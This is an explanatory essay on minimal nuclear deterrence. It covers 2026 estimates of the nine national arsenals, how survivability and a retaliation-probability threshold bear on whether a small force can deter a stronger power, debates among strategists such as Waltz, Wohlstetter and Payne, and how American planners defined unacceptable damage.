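# Minimal Nuclear Deterrence: How Few Weapons Can Constrain a Far Stronger Power

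## Small nuclear arsenals and what it means for one to be enough

Minimal nuclear deterrence is the practice of keeping no more nuclear weapons than a state needs to deter attack by threatening retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia have about 86 per cent of the world's warheads, and each of the other seven has somewhere between 60 and 620. Some of those seven face a dominant power, a state with far greater nuclear, conventional and technological strength that might be able to destroy most of their weapons before they fired any. The dispute over minimal deterrence is about whether a small force can still constrain such a power, and how small it can be.

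The definition doesn't specify a number of warheads. *Revisiting 'Minimal Nuclear Deterrence'* (Erästö, 2022) lists proposals for a minimal United States arsenal of 311, 500, 900 and 1,000 warheads. Another proposal instead capped a country's total explosive power at 512 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT), which is less than the combined power of four French submarine warheads. People who agree on the principle can evidently disagree about the size of the arsenal by a factor of a hundred or more.

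### The basic terms

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by changing what they expect to happen if they do. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), in its lecture notes on deterrence, follows the political scientist Glenn Snyder in distinguishing denial from punishment. Deterrence by denial convinces an adversary that its attack will either fail or bring unacceptable losses, while deterrence by punishment threatens it with unacceptable harm afterwards. A state with a few dozen nuclear weapons relies mostly on punishment, because it cannot shoot down a dominant power's missiles or defeat its armies but may be able to destroy some of its cities.

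Much depends on who shoots first. A first strike opens a nuclear exchange, while a second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked. The American strategist Wohlstetter (1958) based his argument in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* on this difference. He pointed out that one outdated atomic bomb could wreck many modern jets and missiles on the ground, so a force that looks formidable in peacetime may be unable to strike second. A first strike meant to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them is called a disarming strike.

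A state has assured retaliation if it could almost certainly deliver a second strike even after a surprise attack. First-strike uncertainty is a lower standard, which requires only that the attacker doubt it would destroy every weapon. Some theorists go further and hold that the mere existence of weapons that might survive is enough to deter, a view they call existential deterrence.

Strategists also sort nuclear plans by target. Counterforce plans target an adversary's nuclear forces, and countervalue plans target its cities and industry. Writers disagree about what countervalue covers. Erästö notes that some use the word only for attacks on cities, while many advocates of minimal deterrence would aim at power stations, transport or arms factories and leave cities out. Some writers class conventional military bases as counterforce targets, and others class them as countervalue. A small arsenal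 cannot support extensive counterforce strikes against a dominant power. The United States has 400 land-based intercontinental missiles in underground silos, and destroying one hardened site can take several warheads. A small nuclear state can instead threaten unacceptable damage, the loss that a planner assumes the adversary would not risk for any likely gain.

### How states protect their weapons

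A silo is a launch tube of steel and concrete, and an attacker has to land a warhead very close to it to destroy the missile inside. But silos cannot move, and satellites can photograph them. According to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a single missile with separately aimed warheads can threaten up to ten silos. A nearby explosion will wreck a mobile launcher, usually a heavy truck, but the attacker has to find it first. Concealment matters for every kind of weapon, and most of all for submarines that carry ballistic missiles. Erästö reports that specialists generally regard these submarines as the best protection available, and Britain relies on them alone.

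Spreading weapons over more sites helps up to a point. Wohlstetter warned that an extra airbase cost the defender much more than an extra warhead cost the attacker. His comparison is an early example of what analysts now call the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on additional weapons.

A state can also plan to launch on warning, firing its missiles while the attacker's are still in the air. The United States and Russia have kept missiles on high alert for decades to avoid losing them on the ground, and China appears to be building the satellites and radars for a similar posture. Launch on warning makes it less important that missiles can survive an attack, but it leaves leaders only a few minutes to decide and makes false alarms more dangerous.

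### The nine arsenals

Kristensen and Korda give these estimates for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. "Stored" warheads would need some preparation before use.

| State | Deployed | Stored | Usable stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 |
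| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 |

Another 2,442 retired warheads await dismantlement, bringing the world total to 12,187. That total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old weapons. The usable stockpile has grown for nine consecutive years, from a low of 9,272 in 2017, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

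The Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, publishes the same stockpile figures, which Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) keep up to date in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*. Largely the same people do the counting for both institutions, so the agreement between them does not confirm the figures.

The quality of the numbers also varies by country. The United States last released its total in 2024 (3,748 warheads as of September 2023), and the estimate for its arsenal starts from that figure. Britain stopped publishing figures for its operational warheads in 2021, and France announced in 2026 that it would no longer disclose the size of its stockpile. New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia had declared their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

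China has never published the size of its arsenal, so Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate it in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) from satellite photographs, military parades, official statements and outside research. They can reach 620 warheads from the forces they observe only by assigning a large number, up to 160, to new silos. They also warn that governments and think tanks tend to build on each other's estimates, sometimes without readers knowing. Even so, they are more confident in the Chinese figure than in those for India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Even allied governments publicly disagree about North Korea's arsenal. South Korea's defence minister put it at 80 to 120 weapons in August 2026, while President Trump put it at 57, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026).

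### Enough for what?

A government might want its nuclear weapons to deter a nuclear attack. It might also want them to deter an invasion or an attempt to overthrow it. Or it might hope they will limit the pressure a dominant power applies in ordinary times through sanctions, blockades, covert operations and small military strikes. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) drew a similar division for the United States between deterring a direct attack, very provocative acts short of one, and lesser acts. His scheme does not fully apply to a weak state, because he expected limited countermeasures, military or not, to deter the lesser acts, and a weak state has few of those to use against a strong one.

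Of these purposes, deterring nuclear attack is the one for which a threat is easiest to believe. A government that has just lost its cities has little left to protect by holding back, so its threat to retaliate is fairly credible. It is harder to ensure that some weapons survive the worst surprise attack the enemy can arrange. If some do, a small number may be enough, since a dominant power seldom stands to gain anything from destroying a small state that would be worth losing several of its own cities. China says its nuclear weapons are only for deterring other countries from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against it, and both China and India say they will never use theirs first.

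Deterring invasion is harder, because the weaker state would probably have to use nuclear weapons first, against an enemy that could retaliate with hundreds. Leaders might do that if they expected to lose power and perhaps their lives. The dominant power knows they are much less likely to do it over a border district.

A weaker state that plans to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional attack may want some to use on ports, airfields or troop concentrations, and others to hold back as a threat against cities so that the enemy does not respond in kind. All of them have to survive days or weeks of conventional bombing. An arsenal large enough to answer a nuclear strike could therefore be too small for this plan, or made up of the wrong weapons. Erästö reports that advocates of minimal deterrence disagree about whether the idea permits first use at all. France, Pakistan, Russia, the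 United Kingdom and the United States keep the option open.

Extra warheads may add very little protection against everyday pressure such as sanctions, because few governments would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over it, however many warheads backed the threat. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases, including some that analysts think have nuclear missions, although Pakistan had about 170 warheads and a policy that allows first use. Both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. Pakistan's arsenal may have helped to keep the strikes limited, but it did not prevent them, even though India's stockpile is barely larger than Pakistan's and India is therefore not a dominant nuclear power.

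### From owned warheads to arriving warheads

The figures in the table are what each state owns. An adversary deciding whether to attack cares about arriving warheads, those that survive the first strike, are launched, pass the defences and explode on their targets. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for any force that has to strike second. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the air defences and destroy the target in spite of shelters or evacuation. A shorter version with five links is enough for most purposes: owned, surviving, launched, penetrating, exploding. If N is the number of warheads owned, and s, l, p and e are the fractions that get past each later link, then the average number of arriving warheads is

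N × s × l × p × e.

Because the fractions multiply, moderate losses at every link leave very little at the end. Suppose a state owns 100 warheads, of which 20 per cent survive. It launches 80 per cent of the survivors, half of those get through the defences, and 90 per cent of the remainder explode as designed. About seven arrive. (These percentages are invented to show the method.)

The average can also mislead an attacker willing to gamble, because many warheads may be destroyed together. If each of the 100 warheads faces independent odds, the chance that none arrives is about 0.06 per cent. If all 100 are on one submarine that the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of sinking, the average is still seven, but the chance that none arrives is at least 80 per cent.

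A surprise attack could destroy most of Britain's warheads. Britain owns about 225, of which about 120 are available for its three operational submarines and about 40 are on the one submarine at sea at any given time. An attack that destroyed everything in port and in storage would leave only those 40, or none if the attacker also found and sank that submarine.

Wohlstetter applied the same reasoning to a journalist's claim that ten bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He estimated that even in strong shelters at ten separate places, each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it. His result depends on the attacker knowing where the shelters are, so it shows the weakness of fixed targets more than of small arsenals.

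Researchers know the most about what weapons states own, although the counts have gaps. They have the least direct evidence about how many of those weapons would survive an attack, because no state has ever attempted a disarming strike on a nuclear-armed adversary. Analysts have to estimate survival from missile accuracy, silo strength and guesses about how well one side can find the other's launchers and submarines.

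Test flights and peacetime practices give some evidence of whether a country could launch its missiles in a war. Most test launches of Russia's new Sarmat missile have failed, including one in 2025 that damaged the launch site. In July 2026, China fired what analysts believe was a JL-2 submarine missile to its full range for the first time, though the Pentagon thought the Chinese navy had already replaced the type. China and India store nearly all their warheads separately from their missiles, and Pakistan stores all of its warheads this way, so crews would have to bring the two together before or during an attack. Someone also has to give the order to launch. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* included decision centres and protected communications among the things that must survive, but counts of missiles and submarines leave them out.

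Evidence on whether missiles would get through defences comes mainly from interceptor trials and from the countermeasures that missile designers build, such as multiple or manoeuvring warheads. Critics of American missile defence doubt that it would work well even against North Korea. The last link is whether the warhead would explode on arrival. North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests, the largest with a yield of more than 150 kilotons. An underground test can prove that a device explodes, but not that it would still explode after the heat and vibration of a long-range missile's descent.

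Knowing exactly how many warheads would arrive would not settle how many a government fears enough to hold back. Planning documents, the history of crises, statistical comparisons, surveys and war games all bear on that question, but none fully avoids the problem that deterrence is visible only when it fails. If no attack comes, deterrence may have worked, or nobody may have meant to attack.

North Korea shows how hard it is to measure what a small nuclear arsenal adds to a country's safety. No one invaded it in the 53 years between the armistice of 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006, when it had artillery within range of Seoul, an alliance with China and a population that any occupier would have had to govern. It still had all three after 2006. The bomb may have made the country much safer, but the absence of an invasion since then cannot show how much. Comparing nuclear states with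 other states does not solve this problem, because governments tend to build nuclear weapons when they already feel threatened. The most useful cases are those in which an adversary seriously considered attacking and left records of why it decided not to. Few such records are public, and the officials who wrote them had their own reasons for choosing which motives to record.

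## The theoretical case that a few weapons deter, and its critics

Governments have left few records of why they decided not to attack a nuclear-armed state, so the case that a few weapons are enough to deter began as an argument about what any leader would fear. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, made the best-known version of it in 1969. He thought political leaders saw nuclear weapons very differently from the strategists who made calculations about them. *The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals* (Forsyth, 2016) quotes his central claim that leaders would recognize in advance that a decision bringing one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities was "a catastrophic blunder". Bundy wrote that ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond anything in history, and that a hundred on a hundred cities was unthinkable.

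Bundy still held this view nine years later. The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons* reported a 1978 talk in which he called think-tank analysts who set acceptable levels of deaths "inhuman". Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, seems to have agreed with him in private. According to Shapley's biography *Promise and Power* (1993), McNamara decided during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that even one Soviet warhead from Cuba on one American city was unacceptable. He later told American planners to threaten far greater damage. The two positions are compatible, because in 1962 McNamara was judging what would deter his own government, and a planner who wants to be sure of deterring another government will add a wide margin.

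Bundy knew the men he described, but they were a small group, most of them in one capital. He had no comparable access to Soviet or Chinese leaders.

### How much doubt an attacker needs

Bundy called his position existential deterrence in "The Bishops and the Bomb", a June 1983 essay in The New York Review of Books. His version required each side to keep enough survivable strength that no leader could suppose he could disarm the other completely, a condition that Wu (2013) quotes in *Certainty of Uncertainty*. Bundy was writing about the United States and the Soviet Union, which met that condition easily.

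Later writers loosened the requirements for deterrence. The political scientist Devin Hagerty, in a study of the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, introduced the term first-strike uncertainty and argued that a small doubt in the attacker's mind was enough. The historian Marc Trachtenberg had already gone further in a 1985 article on the Cuban crisis, arguing that deterrence required only "the mere existence of nuclear forces". He reasoned that any armed conflict between nuclear states carries some risk of becoming a nuclear war, whatever the two governments say or do, and that leaders who know this act more cautiously.

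A state with twenty missiles, all in garrisons that enemy satellites have found, would fail Bundy's condition because the enemy could destroy all twenty. It might still meet Hagerty's if the enemy suspects it has others, and it would meet Trachtenberg's simply by having the missiles.

Wu lists the possible sources of an attacker's doubt. The attacker may not know how many weapons there are or where they are. It may know and still be unable to hit them, because the defender has put them in tunnels or on the far side of a mountain. Mobile launchers are also hard to hit. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, but no evidence emerged that it had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Concealment can also leave an attacker unsure that it has found every weapon, even when it has. For this reason, China kept its silo locations secret,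 while the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged theirs under arms control treaties.

But mobile missiles protect a country much less if they stay in their garrisons in peacetime, because a surprise attack could hit them there. Wu notes that weaker states usually keep their mobile missiles in garrison.

The American international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz built the fullest theory on these foundations in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He thought the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely. He argued that an attacker can safely strike a small force only if it is certain how many warheads there are, where they are, and that none will be moved or fired first. A poor state could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let others infer a larger number. In 1962 the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command promised that a strike would destroy 90 per cent of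 the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee destroying all of them.

Waltz also argued that uncertainty, which can encourage conventional war, should discourage nuclear war. Governments start conventional wars partly because the uncertain outcome lets each side hope to win, and they expect to survive even if they lose. In a nuclear war, they could not be sure of surviving. Waltz thought that a leader wondering whether to expect the loss of two cities or ten would look for a way to avoid the risk rather than think about running it. Even large errors in estimating the damage would therefore make little difference to deterrence.

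### Threats that leave something to chance

These arguments explain why an attacker might fear retaliation, but not why anyone would believe a weak state's threat to use nuclear weapons first against an invasion, when carrying it out would probably mean the state's own destruction. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling offered an answer he called "the threat that leaves something to chance."

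A government facing invasion can threaten to raise the risk of a nuclear war that neither side intends, rather than threaten to start one deliberately. Dispersing its warheads, putting its crews on alert and continuing to fight each create some chance of such a war. The adversary, which shares the risk, can believe this threat because a leader who would never choose certain destruction might accept a 2 per cent risk of it to stop an invasion. The weaker state doesn't need many warheads for this, but there must be a real chance that events get out of hand. Because that chance is real, a government that relies on such threats often enough may eventually end up in a nuclear war.

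Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, wrote in his memoirs, which Wu quotes, that American retaliation needed to be only 5 per cent credible to deter the Russians, but at least 95 per cent credible to reassure the Europeans. The 5 per cent was an aphorism and not the result of a calculation. Healey was also discussing whether the Americans would fight for their allies, not whether American weapons would survive, which nobody doubted.

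### The threshold p = B/D

A simple decision rule connects these arguments. Let B be what an attacker expects to gain from a disarming strike, after subtracting the ordinary costs of war. Let p be the chance, as the attacker sees it, that nuclear retaliation follows, and let D be the damage that retaliation would do, in the same units as B. If leaving things alone is worth zero, then attacking is worth B − pD. The attacker holds back when

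p × D > B,

so the threshold is p = B/D. If the attacker values the loss at 100 times the gain, any chance of retaliation above 1 per cent is enough. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had expressed the same idea in 1954. To deter major aggression, as Forsyth quotes him, "the probable hurt" need only outbalance "the probable gain". On this rule, Healey's 5 per cent would be sufficient if the Soviet leaders valued the likely loss at more than twenty times whatever they could win.

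The chance p depends on whether the victim would order the use of its weapons and whether they would arrive. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it gives the order and a 20 per cent chance that a warhead then gets through, p is 10 per cent.

Even a fairly good disarming strike can leave a large chance that at least one weapon survives. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten weapons, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 65 per cent. To cut that to 1 per cent, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each weapon. Assuming independence favours the defender, though, because an attacker that has broken the defender's codes might find all ten at once.

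The threshold also changes with the attacker's circumstances, sometimes by a lot. Suppose the attacker thinks it may be struck even if it waits. If q is the chance of that strike and W is the damage it would do, waiting has an expected payoff of −qW, and the attacker holds back only when pD > B + qW. If W equals D, the threshold rises from B/D to B/D + q.

A successful first strike would also leave fewer weapons to retaliate with, so W may be much larger than D. Suppose that waiting carries a 10 per cent chance of losing ten cities, while striking first puts only one city at risk. If the loss of one city outweighs the gain from striking by 100 to 1, the probability of retaliation needed to deter the attack is 101 per cent. Even certain retaliation would not deter that attacker, because striking first has the same expected loss as waiting, one city, and also brings the gain.

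A leader who thinks his regime's survival or his country's lasting dominance is at stake might value success very highly. If he values it at half of D, the damage he fears from retaliation, he will attack unless he puts the chance of retaliation above 50 per cent. If he values it as highly as D, no chance of retaliation, however high, will stop him.

The rule also assumes that leaders give a 1 per cent chance of disaster one-hundredth of the weight of a certain disaster. Some discount small risks far more steeply. If a leader gives the expected damage only a tenth of its proper weight, the chance of disaster needed to deter them is ten times higher. A very cautious leader might give that damage ten times its proper weight, and then a chance of one in a thousand would be enough to deter them.

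| The attacker's situation | Chance of retaliation needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Loss worth 100 times the gain | 1% |
| The same, but a cautious leader gives the damage ten times its weight | 0.1% |
| The same, but a risk-taking leader gives it a tenth of its weight | 10% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of suffering equal damage by waiting | 11% |
| Gain worth half the loss | 50% |
| 10% chance of losing ten cities by waiting, one city at risk by striking | Nothing deters |

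### Weapons that never arrive

Albert Wohlstetter criticised the optimists mainly over p. He estimated that each of ten sheltered bombers had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, which makes the chance that any of them survives at most one in 100,000. Under the rule above, such a force would deter only an attacker that valued its losses at more than 100,000 times its gains. He also questioned D, arguing that a modest civil defence programme might keep the damage from ten bombs on cities tolerable.

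Waltz answered that nuclear forces are rarely this fragile. Warheads are small and light, so a government can hide them, move them, or even send them across a border by truck. If terrorists could hide a bomb, as many people feared, a state surely could too.

Wohlstetter and Waltz were both right about the forces they had in mind. Wohlstetter considered bombers at ten sites known to the enemy, while Waltz considered warheads whose locations the enemy did not know. Their dispute therefore depends on how well an attacker can locate the weapons. Waltz assumed that finding all of them would always be hard. That was reasonable in 1981, but it may not hold if the attacker's intelligence improves.

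Forsyth, who wants the United States to have a smaller arsenal, gives rather little thought to whether a small arsenal would survive an attack. He supposes that a surprise attack destroys half of a force of 100 weapons and concludes that the victim could still strike back 50 times. Half is plausible for a country with submarines at sea, but a state that keeps most of its warheads in a few storage sites could lose nearly all of them.

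### Whether existence alone deters

Lawrence Freedman, the British historian of nuclear strategy, raised a different doubt in the title of a 1988 essay, "I Exist; Therefore I Deter?" If the mere existence of nuclear weapons is enough to deter, a government has no basis for choosing between ten warheads and a hundred, or between carrying them on trucks and on submarines. It also cannot tell in advance which hostile acts its weapons will prevent.

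People who favour small arsenals can accept much of this, because they don't think the choice between ten and a hundred weapons matters much. Forsyth argues that leaders respond to whether a state has nuclear weapons and pay little attention to how many. He cites the political scientist Stephen Walt, who pointed out that American officials would not worry so much about North Korea or Iran getting a bomb if a small arsenal made no difference. Their worry is good evidence that the first few weapons matter, but it doesn't show whether they do as much as the next fifty would.

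Although his 1985 article had set a low requirement for deterrence, Trachtenberg became one of Waltz's sharper critics. In *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a 2002 review in The National Interest, he objected that Waltz treated the deterrent effect as absolute. Waltz thought the 10 per cent of Soviet missiles that might survive had ruled out an attack on Cuba in 1962. Trachtenberg agreed that fear of those missiles restrained the Americans, but he pointed out that they had accepted the confrontation knowing it could lead to general war. He also judged that, without a settlement, they would probably have invaded Cuba at the end of October, even though they believed some of the missiles would be ready to fire.

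Henry Kissinger drew a lesson closer to Waltz's. Forsyth quotes him as saying that the Soviet Union had only 60 to 70 truly strategic warheads at the time, against about 2,000 American ones, and could still have done horrendous damage with whatever survived. The two readings are compatible if the Soviet weapons made an attack less attractive without ruling it out, which would have given Khrushchev time to negotiate. A state relying on existential deterrence can't estimate from one crisis how much time it could count on.

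Trachtenberg also objected that wars often have no clear attacker. In 1939 Hitler wanted Britain to back down over Poland and did not intend to fight it, while Britain hoped that he would back down. The rule p × D > B describes a single government deciding once. In a real crisis each side knows that the other is afraid and can try to exploit that fear, so the advantage goes to whichever is more willing to run risks. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, warned in 1961 that a quick way to get a nuclear war was for both sides to be convinced that neither would fight.

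The weaker side may have an advantage in resolve. Waltz expected a state defending its own territory to have a stronger will than one trying to take it, and a dominant power usually has less at stake in a distant quarrel. However, the weaker state may reach the same conclusion and push too hard. Trachtenberg noted that Soviet foreign policy hardened after the country's first atomic test in 1949, and he thought the two were connected.

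Schwartz and Derber (1989), in *The Nuclear Seduction*, collected many more cases of leaders running such risks. They agree with the minimalists that the number of weapons mattered little, and argue that from about 1960 neither superpower had a superiority it could use. Yet leaders on both sides knowingly risked nuclear war for political goals, mostly in Third World conflicts. If those leaders had treated D as infinite, they would have avoided any action that might lead to nuclear war. Either they were taking risks that Bundy would have called blunders, or they thought the chance of disaster was very small.

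### Opponents who fear other things

American officials have mostly rejected minimal deterrence for their own country, for reasons that Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, gives in *Why US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter* (2016). Payne argues that nobody can know the minimum, because it changes with the opponent and the circumstances. He quotes Glenn Snyder, who guessed in 1961 that the threshold for deterring the Soviet Union was nearer to ten cities than to two or fifty, but admitted that no one knew. Payne adds that some leaders have knowingly accepted a high risk of ruin to their societies for a goal they valued more. American planners came to believe that Soviet leaders cared more about their army, weapons and own grip on power than about cities.

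Forsyth argues that no arsenal, large or small, could deter leaders who were insensitive to punishment. This only partly answers Payne's objection, because the leaders Payne has in mind do fear punishment. But they fear losing different things, some of them in deep bunkers that a small arsenal could not destroy. The problem is probably worse for a weak state facing a dictator who could survive retaliation underground than for one facing an elected government.

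Much of the rest of Payne's case concerns the United States, which has promised to protect more than 30 allies and wants options for limiting a nuclear war once it has begun. A small state that wants only to be left alone has made no such promises. It also could not adopt Payne's remedy of a large and varied arsenal, because its realistic choices are a small force or none.

One of his points carries over to weak states. He quotes McNamara's warning in 1962 that using a minimal force against the cities of a major nuclear power would be "tantamount to suicide". An attacker could exploit this by aiming its first strike at the weapons and sparing the cities. The victim's leaders, left with perhaps three missiles, would know that firing them could lead to the destruction of every city they still had, and might well decide not to. But the attacker can't rely on that, since the strike might kill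 enormous numbers of people, and the survivors might be officers with orders to fire. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that some weapons could get through and a 10 per cent chance that anyone would launch them. The overall chance of retaliation is 2 per cent, which is still above the threshold for deterrence when the loss is worth 100 times the gain.

### The temptation to fire early

A government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack has a reason to use them before it loses them. This may be the most serious objection to relying on a vulnerable force, because it affects both sides' calculations. If the weaker state gets ready to fire at the first sign of an attack, the dominant power raises its estimate of q. That raises the threshold and makes a disarming strike more attractive, which gives the weaker state more reason to fire early.

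Waltz knew about this problem and distinguished preventive war, in which a strong state attacks a weaker one before it can grow stronger, from pre-emption, in which a state strikes because it expects to be attacked. He also set three requirements for a deterrent force. Part of it must appear able to survive an attack and retaliate, its survival must not depend on firing quickly in response to what may be a false alarm, and it must be secure against accidental or unauthorized use. He thought new nuclear states would meet these requirements because no government wants a fragile force, and because every nuclear power had got through an early period of crude weapons without losing control of them.

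Scott Sagan, a political scientist who debated Waltz in a book they wrote together, trusted armed forces less than Waltz did. According to Trachtenberg's review, Sagan argued that military organisations left to themselves may fail to protect their weapons, and that accidents happen. United Nations inspectors in the 1990s found that an Iraqi bomb design was so unstable that the weapon might have gone off if it fell off a desk.

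The record of success Waltz cited covered only about seven countries. His requirements also conflict. The easiest way to make a few warheads hard to find is to scatter them, but scattered crews may need authority to fire on their own if the capital is destroyed. Waltz thought this was manageable with ten or twenty weapons, and in peacetime it probably is. In a crisis, though, the weaker state would be dispersing its warheads just as the dominant power was looking for signs that they were about to be used.

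### Values that theory cannot supply

No one can work out p, D or B by reasoning alone. Neither state knows p, because the weaker one can't be sure what the dominant power has secretly learned about its forces, and the dominant power can't be sure what it has missed. Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of p, which the defender can only guess. Wu argues that Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who claimed in 2006 that the United States could disarm China, assumed unreasonably good American intelligence. He also criticises Avery Goldstein, who argued that uncertainty was enough to protect China, for not asking whether there was enough of it. Wu instead looked to Chinese history to find how much uncertainty is enough.

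D is uncertain because leaders differ. Bundy and McNamara thought that losing one city was too much, and Payne is right that another leader might disagree. B can change within days. It may be small in a border dispute but enormous once a government believes that its rival is about to strike or gain a lasting advantage. If D could be anywhere from 2 to 1,000 times B, the threshold could be anywhere from 50 per cent down to 0.1 per cent. A state with a 5 per cent chance of retaliating would be safe if the threshold were 0.1 per cent but in great danger if it were 50 per cent, and its leaders might not know where the threshold was until a crisis came.

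## How American and British planners defined unacceptable damage

Nobody can work out from theory how much damage will deter a government, but planners in Washington and London had to choose a figure to decide how many missiles and submarines to buy. The death tolls that ministers and senior officials proposed as sufficient range from one million to 55 million. Some of their figures count all the weapons a country owns, while others count only those that explode on their targets.

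### The Navy's finite deterrent

The US Navy made the first official proposal for a minimal American force in the late 1950s, while developing Polaris, a missile launched from submerged submarines. In December 1957 a group under Rear Admiral Roy Johnson argued that deterrence depended on the "assured delivery of rather few weapons". The group calculated that ten delivered weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as a hundred. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, turned this argument into a policy called finite deterrence (see Burr's 2009 history, *How Much is Enough?*). The submarines would threaten a limited list of targets, mainly Soviet control centres and industry. Because the Soviets could not find the submarines, no president would have to fire the missiles in a hurry.

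In August 1959 Maurice Stans, President Eisenhower's budget director, described a briefing on the Navy's plan for 45 submarines, with 29 deployed at all times. According to a White House staff note in the National Security Archive's *POLARIS*, that force could destroy 232 targets, which the briefers considered enough to destroy all of Russia. It would cost $7 billion to $8 billion, plus $350 million a year to run. Stans asked why the country would then need any other missiles, bombers or overseas bases, and was told that this was someone else's problem.

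The Navy's plan called for warheads to reach 232 targets. Some later accounts mistake this figure for the number of missiles, which makes the plan look much smaller than it was. Each submarine carried 16 missiles, so the Navy was asking for 720, with 464 of them at sea. Since 232 is exactly half of 464, the planners may have expected half the missiles at sea to fail.

The Navy had its own reasons for thinking that a small force aimed at cities was enough. Harvey Sapolsky explains in Sokolski's collection *Getting MAD* (2004) that early Polaris missiles were too inaccurate to hit anything much smaller than a city. They were also expensive, initially estimated to cost four times as much as land-based missiles for the same payload. The Air Force had its own reasons to disagree, since it wanted a large missile force to attack Soviet weapons. It won the argument, and the first unified American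 war plan assigned more than 3,200 weapons to over a thousand targets.

Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force, argued in a 1959 critique (posted by The Black Vault, an online document archive) that, budgets aside, even 10 million Russian dead might not deter Soviet leaders who expected to lose far more by waiting. Robert McNamara also rejected minimum deterrence in September 1961, his first year as defence secretary. He thought a minimum force could not hit the most important military targets in retaliation and would not frighten the Soviet Union enough to protect America's allies.

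### McNamara's assured destruction

By December 1964 McNamara was using a test much closer to the Navy's. In a U.S. Department of Defense memorandum to President Johnson, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, he defined assured destruction as the ability to destroy the Soviet Union and China as viable societies, even after a well-planned surprise attack on American forces. He admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction this required, but thought it reasonable to assume that killing 25 per cent of the Soviet population, about 55 million people, and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would be "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation".

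His staff calculated what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do if they reached Soviet cities. (A megaton is a thousand kilotons.)

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 11% | 50% |
| 200 | 46 million | 19% | 65% |
| 400 | 68 million | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 94 million | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 49% | 80% |

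The first hundred warheads would kill an average of 250,000 people each. Those between the 400th and the 800th would kill about 65,000 each, because no large cities would be left to target. After about the 850th, each extra warhead would fall on a town of fewer than 20,000 people. Four hundred delivered warheads would slightly exceed both thresholds in McNamara's criterion, and doubling that number would destroy only another 3 per cent of Soviet industry.

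To deliver that many, the United States would have to own more. McNamara's staff estimated that attacking 150 Soviet cities would take 540 silo-based Minuteman missiles or 640 Polaris missiles. If the Soviet Union defended 15 cities and fired 300 missiles at the silos, the attack would take 950 Minutemen. Losses to a Soviet strike also changed which missile was cheaper. A later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* put the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of payload at $4.5 million on Minuteman and $14.2 million on Polaris. After a heavy Soviet attack, each thousand pounds that survived and worked would have cost $62 million on Minuteman and $31.8 million on Polaris.

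The criterion changed over the next few years, and by 1968 McNamara wanted to be able to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in his Systems Analysis Office, later called the standard a judgment that he had reached and that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. They estimated, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, that 200 delivered warheads would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry. A small change in the percentages therefore lowered the requirement from about 400 delivered warheads to about 200.

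McNamara also had a budget to defend. The Air Force was lobbying for thousands of Minutemen, and a fixed standard of sufficient damage gave him a reason to refuse. *In the Shadow of MAD*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes his adviser William Kaufmann as saying in 1996 that assured destruction was primarily "a device to try to fend off the Air Force". Assured destruction was never a plan for fighting a war. McNamara wrote in the 1964 memorandum that if deterrence failed, firing everything at cities would be a poor use of the force, and that some of it should be used against Soviet weapons not yet launched.

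He later came to favor a smaller force. In 1986 he wrote that "five hundred or fewer warheads" were sufficient for deterrence, and credited the Navy with proposing such a plan in the 1950s.

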